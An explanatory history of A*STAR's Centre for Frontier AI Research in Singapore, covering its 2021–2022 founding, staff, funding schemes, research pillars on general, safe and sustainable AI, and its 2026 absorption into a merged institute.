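# The founding of A*STAR's Centre for Frontier AI Research in Singapore, 2022

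## A*STAR and the centre's place within it

The Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR, pronounced "see-far") is a unit for fundamental AI research within the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), Singapore's lead public research and development agency. Its director took up the post in January 2022, and the centre officially opened on 7 December 2022. It is unrelated to the Center for Applied Rationality in California, which has the same initials.

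### An agency between universities and industry

A*STAR is a Singaporean statutory board, a public body that has its own legal existence, board and chief executive and answers to a ministry without being one of its departments. In 2022 it answered to the Ministry of Trade and Industry, which has since become the Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry. The agency began in 1991 as the National Science and Technology Board and took its present name in January 2002.

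Two councils oversee A*STAR's research, the Biomedical Research Council for the life sciences and the Science and Engineering Research Council for the physical sciences, engineering and computing. In its annual report for the year to March 2022, A*STAR listed ten research entities on the biomedical side and eight on the engineering side. It had more than 5,800 staff on 31 March 2022, including technicians, administrators and commercial staff as well as scientists. Chan Lai Fung, then chairman of the board, was also permanent secretary for national research and development at the National Research Foundation, which plans and funds research across Singapore. Her two roles gave the agency a close link to national research policymakers.

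A*STAR describes its job as bridging the gap between academia and industry. In the results it chose to publish for that year, 17.2 per cent of its publications were among the world's most highly cited tenth, 79 companies took up 88 licences to its technology, and it counted 12 successful spin-off companies. Under a secondment scheme that dates from 2003, more than 950 of its researchers and engineers had also gone to work in over 850 local firms by late 2021. One of them, an engineer who spent about a year at the start-up SoundEye from July 2019, helped to design a sound recognition platform that the company turned into two products.

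### AI at A*STAR before CFAR

The engineer at SoundEye came from the Institute for Infocomm Research (I²R), one of two A*STAR institutes that already did a good deal of AI. I²R dated from 2002 and worked on information and communications technology, or "infocomm" in Singaporean shorthand. Much of its AI work went into systems for particular users. In its annual report for the year to March 2022, A*STAR describes work with the civil aviation authority on using AI to predict air traffic demand, improve flight paths and transcribe radio calls between the ground and the cockpit. For the engineering group ST Engineering, I²R built software that finds fires in publicly uploaded videos, estimates how intense they are and what is burning, and picks out hazardous objects. In September 2021, I²R and the government's Home Team Science and Technology Agency tried out a patrol robot in the Toa Payoh district,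 thinking it could discourage bad bicycle parking and smoking in prohibited places.

The second institute, the Institute of High Performance Computing (IHPC), opened in 1998 and worked on simulation before it took up AI. An older profile, Asia Research News' *Institute of High Performance Computing, Singapore*, gives its purpose as leadership in high performance computing, as a resource for scientific inquiry. A*STAR later described the purpose as leadership in "computational modelling, simulation and AI". The biographies in A*STAR's *Management*, the page on IHPC's leadership, describe work in two of its departments. Computing & Intelligence worked on machine learning that builds in the laws of physics, and on federated learning, which trains one model on several owners' data without pooling the data. Its partners included transport operators, hospitals and manufacturers. In Social & Cognitive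 Computing, computer scientists and psychologists worked together on software that infers people's traits and interests. IHPC's projects in the year to March 2022 included an agreement with the port operator PSA to develop software for managing a large fleet of automated container vehicles, and a tool that gauges commuters' feelings about public transport from their social media posts, including sarcastic ones.

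A*STAR had an office to coordinate AI, called Artificial Intelligence, Analytics and Informatics. It was one of seven "horizontal technology programme offices", and Lim Keng Hui headed it while also running IHPC.

Another AI unit therefore had to offer something other than more AI researchers. Nearly every project above applies AI to the needs of an airport, a port or a police force. A place where researchers could focus on the problems of AI itself seems to have been scarcer. The annual report may overstate this pattern, because an agency with a mission to help industry will use it to showcase industrial partners. IHPC was also working on federated learning and physics-based machine learning, which are research topics in their own right, so A*STAR probably did not lack research on AI itself but gave it less emphasis.

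A*STAR says in *Fundamental AI*, a web page on its research, that applied AI rests on more fundamental work on generic models, general-purpose capabilities, methods and theories, and that this work is "concentrated in" CFAR. The institutes take the applied side. For example, I²R would make the fire detector work on Singaporean footage, while CFAR would study why image recognition fails on footage unlike anything in its training data. In *Director's Message*, a short welcome, CFAR's director, Ivor Tsang, adds the task of training a new generation of AI scientists.

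In practice, the division between fundamental and applied work is loose. Tsang, the centre's director, leads a project on designing lightweight alloys and composites with generative AI, which sounds like applied work. *Design Beyond What You Know*, the project notice from the national AI programme, AI Singapore, lists two materials scientists from IHPC and one from the Institute of Materials Research and Engineering among the co-investigators. According to Tsang's A*STAR profile, *Prof Ivor Tsang*, he also oversees a maritime AI programme, apparently the same one that an IHPC department led with industry partners. A*STAR calls CFAR's work use-inspired basic research, meaning research that seeks fundamental understanding on questions of practical importance, so alloy design can be a suitable subject for the centre. The terms "fundamental" and "applied" therefore describe each body's main emphasis,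 but they are a poor guide to who will work on a given project.

### A centre, and probably a guest of IHPC

A*STAR's list of research institutes includes the National Metrology Centre and the Advanced Remanufacturing and Technology Centre, so a unit's structure is a better guide to its status than its name. An institute is a standing organisation with a full management. IHPC, for example, had an executive director, a deputy, a director for each research department, and its own heads of corporate services and business development. CFAR is smaller, with a director and a group of researchers working on one theme, and nothing public suggests that it had a comparable administration of its own.

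A*STAR's own lists support this. Its annual report for the year to March 2022 names I²R and IHPC among the agency's science and engineering research entities, but does not list CFAR there or among the national platforms, programme offices or joint institutions, although a short item 26 pages later announces the centre's formation. Timing could explain this omission, because the centre was only months old, but it does not explain why CFAR was still missing from the same list in the report for the year to March 2023. By then A*STAR had updated the list to show the new name of its chemicals institute, and CFAR had been officially open for more than three months.

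CFAR does appear in A*STAR's *Biomedical Research Entities*, a website menu from about 2024 that also covers engineering, despite its title. It is listed after the eight science and engineering institutes, among programmes and shared facilities. These include a pharmaceutical innovation programme, a quantum innovation centre and the A*STAR Computational Resource Centre, which A*STAR says provides computing and storage to its entire research community. As of October 2025, the list of institutes in A*STAR's menu still included I²R and IHPC but not CFAR.

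A unit without a line of its own in the annual report still needs someone to employ its staff and run its payroll. The evidence points to IHPC:

- In the *Management* page, A*STAR presents Tsang, as director of CFAR, among IHPC's own managers, between the heads of two IHPC research units.
- An advertisement of 29 August 2025, A*STAR's *Research Scientist (CFAR), IHPC at ASTAR Agency for Science Technology and Research* (2025), attaches the post to both bodies in its title. So does a second one, A*STAR's *Research Scientist (CFAR), IHPC*, for work on safe and trustworthy AI.
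- IHPC signed the agreement with RIKEN, the Japanese research organisation, that belongs to CFAR's early history.

Other evidence suggests that CFAR was more than an IHPC department with a grander name. CFAR had an entry in the agency-wide menu, while IHPC's departments did not. AI Singapore's notice of the alloy project gives Tsang's affiliation as CFAR and the two materials scientists' as IHPC, a distinction with little point if CFAR were merely part of IHPC. When A*STAR announced the centre, it gave the purpose as advancing AI research "within the A*STAR scientific community and the wider research ecosystem", with no mention of IHPC. That statement shows what A*STAR intended, but not how widely CFAR worked. The alloy project is better evidence of that because it involved a second institute.

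It seems most likely that IHPC housed CFAR administratively while the centre's remit covered the whole agency. This inference is firmer for 2025 than for 2022, because the dated advertisement comes from more than three years after the founding. The management page mixes entries of different ages, listing both Lim Keng Hui and Su Yi, a later head, as IHPC's executive director. The agency's organisation charts for March 2022 and March 2023 stop at the level of the councils and show no institutes. No public charter, board paper or chart gives CFAR's reporting line at its founding.

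### The merger of 2026

IHPC no longer exists as a separate institute. Tan (2025), in *Strengthening Singapore's Scientific Foundations for the Next Decade*, announced that A*STAR would merge it with I²R. Tan Chorh Chuan, by then the agency's chairman, made the announcement at a scientific conference on 9 December 2025, four days after the government announced RIE2030, its research funding plan for 2026 to 2030. Tan argued that data, AI and computing power now work best together, and that one institute could hold the "full stack" of the three. The merged institute would support national efforts in AI, supercomputing, quantum computing and large-scale digital twins (computer models that mirror a real system). It would also develop "bilingual" researchers, fluent both in AI and in the science or industry they apply it to.

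The new body, the Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC), began work on 1 July 2026. In its press release, A*STAR said all earlier projects of the two institutes would continue under the new name. Neither the speech nor the press release mentions CFAR.

IAIC's work leans towards application. In *About A*STAR IAIC*, Su, who ran IHPC before becoming IAIC's executive director, stresses speed, scale and "real-world deployment". Most of the institute's six "chapters" of expertise, as described in A*STAR's *Research Capabilities*, aim to get AI into use in fields such as semiconductors and healthcare. So the old division of labour has broadly survived, with one overlap that may matter. The chapter on safety and security covers AI safety and red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and CFAR also works on safe AI. Although the chapter's brief is explicitly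 applied research, two groups in the same organisation now work on AI safety. Staff cross over as well. Joey Zhou, whose research programmes the second CFAR advertisement was hiring for, now heads IAIC's chapter on applied AI systems and agents.

They are in the same institute because CFAR is now part of IAIC. In August 2026, A*STAR listed the centre on IAIC's management page under "Centres/Programmes", next to the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, with Tsang as its "Research Director". The heads of IAIC's application sectors have the same title, which puts Tsang at roughly their level. A*STAR's agency-wide list of research institutes from the same month includes IAIC and again omits CFAR. This would be expected if IHPC had hosted CFAR and its successor, IAIC, had inherited it, though a reorganisation could also have moved the centre there for the first time.

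The centre kept its name after the merger. In September 2026 A*STAR's website still introduced it as the A*STAR Centre for Frontier AI Research, "established in 2022", and listed Tsang simply as "Director". CFAR's own news page on the A*STAR site, *News*, continued without a break after the merger, with announcements including 11 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in October 2026 and a CFAR showcase in November. The management page groups people under headings but does not show whom Tsang reports to. The centre appears to report to Su Yi as head of IAIC, but A*STAR has not said so in any of these documents.

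## How the centre was set up and staffed

A*STAR gave CFAR's founding year as 2021 in a July 2022 notice, but gives it as 2022 on its current website. The two years probably refer to different events, since A*STAR formed the centre in 2021, but the director arrived and the centre officially opened in 2022.

### From formation to opening

The evidence for 2021 comes from A*STAR's *International Collaboration for Education and Research in AI* (2022), a notice about an agreement with Japanese researchers, which describes CFAR as "Formed in 2021". A*STAR published the notice at most a year and a half after the event, so it deserves more weight than "Established in 2022" on the centre's current home page. That later date may refer to the director's arrival or to the opening. A workshop notice from RIKEN AIP (2025), the Japanese partner, describes CFAR as "Officially opened in 2022", which is compatible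 with both dates.

The month the centre was set up is harder to find. The two oldest items in A*STAR's list of CFAR news date from 1 October and 9 November 2021. In the October item, A*STAR congratulates Joey Zhou, "Senior Scientist" at CFAR, on a research grant. If the wording hasn't changed since publication, the centre had a name and at least one scientist by October 2021.

The November item, about a fellowship for Basura Fernando, gives a reason for doubt. The label on its picture places him at CFAR, but the text, A*STAR's *NRF Fellowship*, describes him as a scientist in IHPC's Social & Cognitive Computing department and does not mention CFAR. A*STAR therefore put at least one piece of IHPC news on the CFAR list, perhaps long afterwards, and could have updated Zhou's title in the same way. The list in this form dates from May 2024. So 2021 looks sound as the year of formation, but the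 month remains unknown.

A*STAR gives January 2022 as the start of Tsang's term as director, and its *IEEE Fellow* (2022), a notice dated 13 January, already uses that title for him. IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine (2022) gave him the same title in its May issue, which provides confirmation from outside A*STAR.

CFAR was active well before its official opening. On 30 May 2022 it held a talk in its Distinguished Professor Lecture Series, which A*STAR advertised in *Computer Vision and Graphics for Real-World Challenges* (2022). The speaker, Yeung Sai-Kit, discussed research with uses from city planning to seafloor surveying.

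On 13 July, IHPC, as CFAR's probable host, signed a memorandum of understanding with RIKEN's Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP). They planned to work together on fundamental machine-learning algorithms and their theory, within CFAR's three research pillars. They also planned to exchange researchers, engineers and students, publish in leading conferences and journals, and organise workshops. A*STAR did not state a funding amount or the number of exchanges.

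The agreement led to joint workshops. RIKEN AIP (2022) reported that the first took place at A*STAR on 16 December 2022, where seven RIKEN AIP researchers gave lectures and about 40 more followed remotely. A*STAR's programme included talks on robust computer vision, ways to make machine learning more efficient, and whether compressing a model saves energy. The workshops were still running in November 2025, when RIKEN AIP counted more than 80 researchers at one in Tokyo. At least one person seems to have moved between the partners. Atsushi Nitanda, who spoke in 2022 as a visiting scientist at RIKEN AIP, is listed as an investigator on what looks like a later CFAR staff list.

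### The opening on 7 December 2022

The centre officially opened during the A*STAR CFAR AI Symposium 2022. According to A*STAR (2022), four people took part in the "light up ceremony": Frederick Chew, the agency's chief executive; Lim Keng Hui, assistant chief executive for the Science and Engineering Research Council; Ong Yew Soon, A*STAR's Chief AI Scientist; and Tsang. All four held posts at A*STAR, and the agency mentions no minister or other outside guest of honour. As a former head of IHPC, Lim knew the agency's existing AI work well.

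A panel discussion, "The Frontier of AI and CI", closed the event. CI stands for computational intelligence, a branch of AI that includes neural networks, fuzzy logic and algorithms modelled on evolution. Six of the seven panellists represented the Computational Intelligence Society of the IEEE, the international engineering association:

- James Keller, the society's president
- Yaochu Jin, its president-elect
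- Jonathan Garibaldi, Carlos Coello Coello and Georgios Yannakakis, who each edited one of the IEEE's journals
- Mengjie Zhang, one of the society's distinguished lecturers

The seventh was Yonggang Wen, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore.

These visitors were probably in the city already. IEEE (2022) held its Symposium Series on Computational Intelligence in Singapore from 4 to 7 December, so A*STAR could assemble an international panel on the conference's last day. *The Latest*, A*STAR's list of AI news, dates the symposium 2 December, which is probably when A*STAR posted or scheduled the item. The agency's lists are imprecise about dates. An article on AI and sustainability is dated 16 March 2022 on CFAR's list and 18 March on *The Latest*. The better date for the symposium is 7 December, which appears in the account of the ceremony and fits the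 conference dates.

### The director and the adviser

A*STAR recruited Tsang from the University of Technology Sydney, where he was professor of artificial intelligence. He was also research director of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, which A*STAR describes as the largest of its kind in Australia.

Tsang's main research subjects include transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned from one set of data on a related problem with few labelled examples, and weak supervision, in which a model learns from labels that are incomplete or wrong. He has also worked on picking out the few features that matter in data with an enormous number of them. The IEEE made him a Fellow for his work on large-scale machine learning and transfer learning. This background suited a centre that planned to study how models perform on unfamiliar data.

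Tsang led the centre and Ong advised it, according to A*STAR's 2022 call for research fund applicants. Ong had been at the agency longer. A*STAR's *Professor Ong Yew Soon* dates his appointment as Chief AI Scientist to 1 May 2019. He held that post alongside a President's Chair in computer science at NTU, where he had run the School of Computer Science and Engineering from 2016 to 2018. He also directed NTU's Data Science and AI Research Centre and co-directed a joint laboratory with the telecoms company Singtel.

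Ong's best-known work is in evolutionary and memetic computation, two optimisation methods. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of possible solutions, selects the better ones, and varies and combines them over many rounds. A memetic algorithm adds a step that improves each candidate by searching similar solutions. Ong was the founding editor of an IEEE journal on computational intelligence, so the panel at the opening came largely from his field.

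Ong may have done more to set up the centre than the title of adviser suggests. A*STAR's *Clarivate's List of Highly Cited Researchers 2025* calls him "instrumental in establishing" CFAR. He was already Chief AI Scientist in 2021, before Tsang started, so he is the most likely person to have done the preparatory work. But A*STAR gave him this credit several years later, in a notice celebrating an honour, and did not describe what he had done. Neither of the news items from late 2021 names a head of the centre. Ong left both of his 2019 posts in 2026. According to A*STAR's *Prof Ong Yew Soon*, he is now a Distinguished AI Fellow at the agency and holds another chair at NTU.

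### The first researchers

CFAR shared many of its early researchers with A*STAR's existing institutes. The evidence comes from notices in 2021 and 2022 and from A*STAR's *Our Team*, an undated staff list that appears to be CFAR's. The list probably dates from after 2022, because Zhang Mengmi, a CFAR scientist in November of that year, is on it as an adjunct member. These are the affiliations of six researchers who feature in the centre's early news:

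| Researcher | Connection with CFAR | Other A*STAR institute |
|---|---|---|
| Basura Fernando | On CFAR's news list for November 2021; research scientist in an undated profile | IHPC |
| Joey Zhou | Senior scientist, certainly by December 2022 and perhaps by October 2021 | IHPC |
| Li Xiaoli | Investigator, February 2022 | I²R |
| Cheston Tan | Senior scientist, July 2022 | IHPC |
| Nancy Chen | On CFAR's news list for September 2022; investigator on the undated staff list | None given |
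| Zhang Mengmi | Scientist, November 2022; later adjunct member | None given |

Among the IHPC researchers, the evidence of a second post is clearest for Fernando, because A*STAR's *Dr Basura Fernando* lists him as holding posts at both IHPC and CFAR. For Zhou and Tan, the only evidence of an IHPC connection is the label on their pictures in the staff list. IHPC probably employed CFAR's staff, so that label may only show who paid them. The I²R label on Li's picture is better evidence of a second post, because nothing suggests that I²R handled CFAR's administration.

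A*STAR distinguished between the centre's own scientists and those with joint appointments. In the programme for the December 2022 workshop, A*STAR listed nine of its researchers as speakers, besides Tsang and Ong. Six had the title of scientist or senior scientist at CFAR: Guo Qing, Lyu Yueming, Pan Yuangang, He Tiantian, Sun Zhu and Zhou. Two more, Sun Ying and Foo Chuan Sheng, were each listed as "CFAR Joint Appointee". The last, Shi Zenglin, was listed only under A*STAR.

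The later staff list suggests even more sharing. It has nine investigators, two early-career investigators and 12 adjunct members. Of the 11 investigators, four have I²R in their picture labels and three have IHPC. Sharing staff would have let CFAR assemble experienced people quickly, without recruiting all its researchers from outside. It also makes the centre's size hard to judge, since a joint appointee might have spent most of the week at another institute.

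### Funds for independent research

The A*STAR CFAR Research Fund had two schemes, with applications due by 1 August 2022. A*STAR said both would let exceptional researchers "independently pursue exciting new directions" in fundamental AI, alongside colleagues with strong records at leading AI conferences and journals. Candidates had to send a CV to the centre's "talent" address, which suggests that A*STAR meant to use the fund partly for recruiting. It is unclear how well this worked, as CFAR's news list has no item about winners in the three months after the deadline.

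The NRF Fellowship offered independence for longer, supporting early-career researchers who run their own projects in Singapore over five years. A*STAR's *Dr Basura Fernando Awarded 14th NRF Fellowship* reports ten awards from 154 eligible applications in Fernando's round. His project aims to build models that watch a video and infer why the people in it act as they do. It combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with symbolic methods, which reason with explicit concepts and rules.

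Zhang's fellowship followed a year later. A*STAR's *NRF Fellowship* (2022), a notice of 21 November, describes her plan to study how people use memory to guide their eyes when they look for something, such as a friend in a crowd, and then build similar abilities into AI. She already led a group, the Deep NeuroCognition lab.

The fellowships probably did more to give existing researchers independence than to bring new ones to A*STAR. Fernando was working at IHPC when he won his. Zhang had appeared in CFAR's news nine months before she won hers, when A*STAR's *Recipient for AI Singapore Research Grant Call 2021* described her project with Sun Ying. They wanted to teach a system to recognise new kinds of object in a video stream without forgetting the old ones or storing much past data. In the same call, Li won support for models that detect when incoming data differ from anything they have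 processed before, and then adapt.

Other early grants came from A*STAR itself. Its Central Research Fund supported Zhou's work on AI that can run on small devices with little computing power. In July 2022, A*STAR (2022) announced an award from the same fund for Tan, who aimed to teach models relationships between things from a few well-chosen examples. That October, A*STAR also gave seed funding to two of the centre's early-career scientists, Pan and Liu Ping. Pan would use scientists' preferences to guide the design of DNA sequences and proteins. Liu Ping would sharpen images of particular kinds of object so that people and machines could identify them more easily.

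A*STAR gave neither a headcount nor a founding budget in its notices of the RIKEN agreement and the opening. Tsang's welcome message describes a team of "exemplary AI researchers" but does not give its size. The notices and the workshop programme from 2022 give CFAR titles to Tsang and 12 other researchers, including Li and the two joint appointees, so the centre had at least 13 researchers. The true number was probably higher, because people tend to appear in such documents only when they win a grant or give a talk. The budget cannot be estimated in a similar way because the award notices do not state how much each researcher received.

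## The mandate and the three first research pillars

A*STAR's *Vision & Mission* gives CFAR a broad mandate. The vision is a "world-class AI Centre" that pushes the boundaries of AI research and has economic and scientific impact nationally and globally. The mission is to develop next-generation AI technologies, create "a new AI Peak of Excellence for ...", and gain and keep visibility in Singapore and abroad. A*STAR sets no targets for these aims and does not explain "peak of excellence", though the phrase suggests gathering strong researchers in one place. The desire for visibility may explain why so much of the centre's early news concerns fellowships, prizes and rankings of scientists.

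### Use-inspired basic research

Almost any AI laboratory could adopt that mission. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Sustainable Initiatives*, an A*STAR editorial from March 2022, describes the centre's purpose more specifically as "use-inspired basic research in AI", a term from the American political scientist Donald Stokes. In his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes objected to placing all research on a single line from basic to applied. He instead classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether a practical use guides the choice of problem.

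Pure basic research seeks understanding without a practical use in mind, as Niels Bohr did when he worked on the structure of the atom. Pure applied research, such as Thomas Edison's on electric lighting, aims at a practical use and does not pursue understanding for its own sake. Louis Pasteur sought both understanding and practical use when he helped found microbiology while working on spoilage and disease. Stokes called this use-inspired basic research.

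In AI, proving how many examples any algorithm needs to learn a certain kind of pattern is pure basic research. Adjusting a speech recogniser until it works on one airport's radio calls is applied research. Studying why models lose accuracy when conditions change, because hospitals and carmakers need to know, is use-inspired basic research.

This is still a wide category, since most questions about AI have some plausible use, but the research pillars narrowed it. A*STAR had named all three by March 2022 and defined them at the official opening that December.

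### Artificial General Intelligence

A*STAR defined the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) pillar as work to make AI "think and reason in a more human-like fashion". Researchers would combine separate abilities, such as recognising objects and reasoning about them, in models that can generalise what they learn and perform well in unexpected situations.

AGI more commonly means an AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, which a system could do by methods quite unlike human thought. A*STAR's definition describes a direction for research rather than a level of ability. A household robot that reasoned sensibly about an unfamiliar kitchen would count as progress, even if it could not draft a contract or prove a theorem. The pillar's name is therefore weak evidence that A*STAR expected CFAR to build human-level AI.

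A*STAR has defined AGI in different ways. The 2022 definition resembles the aim of an A*STAR programme on "human-centric AI" that Fujitsu described in an undated article. The programme sought machines that "learn like humans" instead of merely matching inputs to outputs. In a later list of CFAR's capabilities, A*STAR described AGI as "capable of solving any complex unseen problem". No person can do that, so this definition is far more demanding than the common one.

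One of the pillar's early themes was counterfactual reasoning, working out what would have happened if something had been different. Given a video of two balls colliding, an ordinary forecasting model predicts where they will roll next. Yanzhu Liu, a scientist at both I²R and CFAR, wanted a model that could use the same video to predict the paths the balls would have taken if one had started faster. Liu's team used structural causal models, sets of equations that describe how each quantity depends on its causes. With these equations, the model can change one cause and calculate the effects on the rest of the system.

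The team presented the method at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2023. A*STAR's *Making machines wonder* (2023) reports that the method was effective on two dynamical systems but gives no figures. The data came from simulations, and the researchers had to pair the training examples by hand. The work was therefore an early step towards human-like reasoning, and the team had not yet tested the method in the unexpected real situations that the pillar was meant to address.

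The pillar has since turned to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A*STAR's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, which features research from 2025, includes two good examples:

- **MermaidFlow** represents an agent's plan as a diagram instead of program code. Software can check the diagram for errors, which lets the system vary and improve the plan over many rounds without breaking it.
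- **Fast Direct** steers a generative model towards a desired result when the only feedback is a score for each attempt. It needs up to 44 times fewer attempts.

### Resilient and Safe AI

The second pillar concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A*STAR's *Research Focus* defines a "safe" model as one that is robust to such shifts and a "resilient" model as one that recovers when robustness fails. Some shifts happen naturally, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. A*STAR also counts deliberate attacks as shifts, in which someone alters an input to cause an error or corrupts the model's training data.

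A hypothetical example shows how a shift does damage. Hospital A trains a model to detect a lung disease from the brightness of a scan. Readings average 100 for healthy patients and 150 for ill patients, with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 20 in each group. The model subtracts 100 from each reading, divides by 20 and flags any patient who scores above 1.5. If each group's readings follow a bell curve, the model catches about 84 of 100 ill patients and wrongly flags about 60 of 900 healthy ones.

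Hospital B's scanner adds 30 to every reading. The average healthy patient there scores (130 − 100) / 20 = 1.5, exactly on the threshold, so the model wrongly flags about 450 of the 900. It also catches 99 of the 100 ill patients, but only because it flags so many people. Its overall accuracy falls from 92 to 55 per cent, although the disease is the same.

A safe model, in A*STAR's sense, would have relied less on overall brightness and lost little accuracy in the move. A resilient model would lose accuracy and then recover it. Staff at hospital B could check a few scans with known diagnoses, notice the extra 30 and have the model subtract 130 instead of 100. The model would then make the same 84 detections and 60 false alarms as before.

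Real networks rely on thousands of such averages, and a shift rarely moves them all by the same amount. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to correct them with very little data. Many image networks standardise their internal measurements much as the model above does, using averages and spreads stored during training. The researchers mixed these stored values with values from a few labelled images of the new kind, and trained only the proportions of the mix. The simplest version of the method has 212 numbers to learn for ResNet-50, a common image network with 26 million parameters. Training so few numbers makes the network less likely to memorise the handful of images and fail on others.

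One of their tests used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals, to measure how well a model spots tumours. Without adaptation, the model classified 70.3 per cent of the new images correctly. One labelled image of each class, tumour and no tumour, raised this to 76.6 per cent, and ten of each raised it to 90.2 per cent. A rival method called Tent reached 91.4 per cent with no labels. But when the researchers ran Tent with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, it scored 64.1 per cent, worse than no adaptation. A hospital without labelled images would struggle to tell whether Tent had improved its model or made it worse. The new method was therefore more reliable on this test, though it required some labelling.

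CFAR's share in this work was modest. All four researchers worked on it at I²R, and only Foo Chuan Sheng was also affiliated with CFAR. A*STAR's *Machine learning models graduate to the real world* (2023) credits both I²R and CFAR, and reports that Zhang's team planned to extend the method to other kinds of networks and data.

### Robustness and alignment

Recovering from distribution shift makes a system more robust, meaning that it performs its task more reliably when conditions change. The system can still be misaligned if that task is not what people want.

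Suppose the two hospitals also use a model to choose patients for extra care. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's future medical costs because they assumed that sicker patients cost more. The model predicts costs accurately at both hospitals, so it passes every test for distribution shift. But it overlooks sick patients who cost little because they cannot afford much treatment. Making the model more robust would not correct this error and would make it more consistent.

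A*STAR's definition does not cover this failure. The pillar had four research areas: defence against attacks, robustness to distribution shifts, continual learning (updating a model as new data arrive) and explainable AI. Explanations could help by revealing that the hospital's model ranks patients by cost, but the developers would still need to decide what it should predict instead. The two problems can also overlap, because a model may learn a stand-in for its intended goal that works in training but fails after a distribution shift.

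The agency was aware of the wider problem. In *A*STAR Explains*, an undated GovInsider article, it warns that machines learn from patterns without understanding the human need behind a task. An A*STAR job advertisement, *Scientist / Senior Scientist (C&I), IHPC*, lists adversarial robustness and alignment as separate topics in AI safety.

Some of CFAR's research most relevant to goals belonged to the AGI pillar. By 2025 the pillar included systems that learn goals from preferences or expert demonstrations, which helps when a goal is hard to write down. But A*STAR's account of the pillar also describes agents that can set their own goals, which would make alignment more important. A*STAR has since advertised a CFAR post in "value alignment" for large language models. The successful candidate would fit models to the values of particular groups of users, a narrower task than ensuring that an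 autonomous agent does what people intend.

### Sustainable AI

The third pillar had two aims, which A*STAR's *Sustainable AI* calls "sustainability of AI" and "AI for sustainability". The first was to reduce the energy, computing power and data that AI needs. The second was to use AI on environmental and climate problems.

Energy use was already a policy concern in Singapore, where the government had paused the building of new data centres in 2019. A*STAR's *Making artificial intelligence work for sustainability*, an opinion article from early 2022, attributes more than 2 per cent of global carbon emissions to data centres. A*STAR also cites an estimate that developing one model emitted 626,000 pounds (about 284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. The figure is extreme because it covers an automated search through many possible designs.

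To reduce AI's own footprint, the centre planned to work on smaller models matched to their hardware, methods that learn from less data, and machine learning for early quantum computers. *Sharpness-Aware Training for Free* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) addressed a related problem, the amount of computation required by a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Networks tend to do better on new data if training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the errors. SAM looks for flat minima by checking at every step how much small changes to the parameters could increase the errors, which doubles the computation.

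Du and colleagues replaced this check with a comparison that costs almost nothing. Their method, SAF, stores the network's output for each training image and compares it with the output three passes through the data later. A sudden change suggests that the network is heading for a sharp minimum, so SAF penalises it. Ordinary training produces these outputs anyway. The researchers reported these results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.28 million training images:

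| Training method | Accuracy | Images processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.0% | 1,627 |
| SAM | 76.9% | 802 |
| SAF | 77.8% | 1,612 |

SAF needed about 14.6 gigabytes of extra memory on ImageNet. A second version cut this to 98 megabytes but ran about 15 per cent slower than ordinary training. SAM also remained slightly more accurate in some tests on smaller datasets.

Du and colleagues measured SAF's speed but not its electricity use, and they did not present it as a climate measure. It uses about half the computing of SAM but no less than ordinary training, so it would save energy only for people who would otherwise have used SAM. It is still a good example of use-inspired basic research, because it addresses a general question about how networks learn and was prompted by a practical problem, the amount of computing SAM needs. A*STAR partly funded the work through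 a grant to Joey Zhou that was labelled "Use-inspired Basic Research". Researchers elsewhere have continued to work on SAM's computing demands, including in *Asynchronous Sharpness-Aware Minimization For Fast and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025), which cites SAF.

The REDS project had a clearer link to energy. Its system detects falls from depth video and can run on a small computer, processing 23 frames per second on 3 watts. A*STAR reports 98.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.3 per cent for an earlier system on the same dataset. REDS is closer to applied research than SAF.

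For the second aim, A*STAR planned to use AI in scientific simulations of environmental problems. AI could make these simulations more accurate, or produce results sooner and with less computing. The AI might use as much energy as it saves, and A*STAR proposed to limit this risk with the efficient methods developed under the first aim. A*STAR's project examples all come from the first aim, so there is less evidence of what the centre achieved on climate.

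### From three pillars to four

A*STAR first seems to have added a pillar called Theory and Optimisation in AI, on the mathematical foundations and efficiency of algorithms. By May 2024, A*STAR also listed AI for Science, which made five. By 2026 there were four, with new names. A*STAR has not published a guide to how the old pillars relate to the new ones, but their descriptions suggest these matches:

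| 2022 | May 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial General Intelligence | Artificial General Intelligence | Agentic Super Intelligence |
| Resilient and Safe AI | Resilient and Safe AI | Ethical and Trustworthy AI |
| Sustainable AI | Sustainable AI | No clear successor |
| Not yet a pillar | Theory and Optimisation in AI | Optimisation in AI |
| Not yet a pillar | AI for Science | AI for Transdisciplinary Science |

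A*STAR uses "super intelligence" to describe autonomous agents that learn, reason, collaborate and keep improving in order to "amplify human expertise". This is more modest than the term's usual meaning, which is AI far more capable than people. The name change from "general" to "agentic" fits the research that the AGI pillar was already doing in 2025.

The science pillar has grown out of work such as Tsang's project on alloys and composites. A*STAR's *8 Papers Accepted at AI4X 2026* covers a model for composite materials that learns to ignore distortions from measurement, and a neural network that builds in the equations of electromagnetism.

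Safety no longer appears in the pillar names, but the description of Ethical and Trustworthy AI still includes "safe, transparent AI" that "acts responsibly". A*STAR's *Research Pillars* has a different version, "safe, fair, explainable, and privacy-preserving". Neither version mentions distribution shift or recovery. The emphasis has moved from whether a model keeps working to how it affects people, and "acts responsibly" could more easily include alignment than the 2022 definition could. Robust learning, part of the older work, is still among the topics of CFAR's *Foundations for Trustworthy and Safe Intelligence Workshop*.

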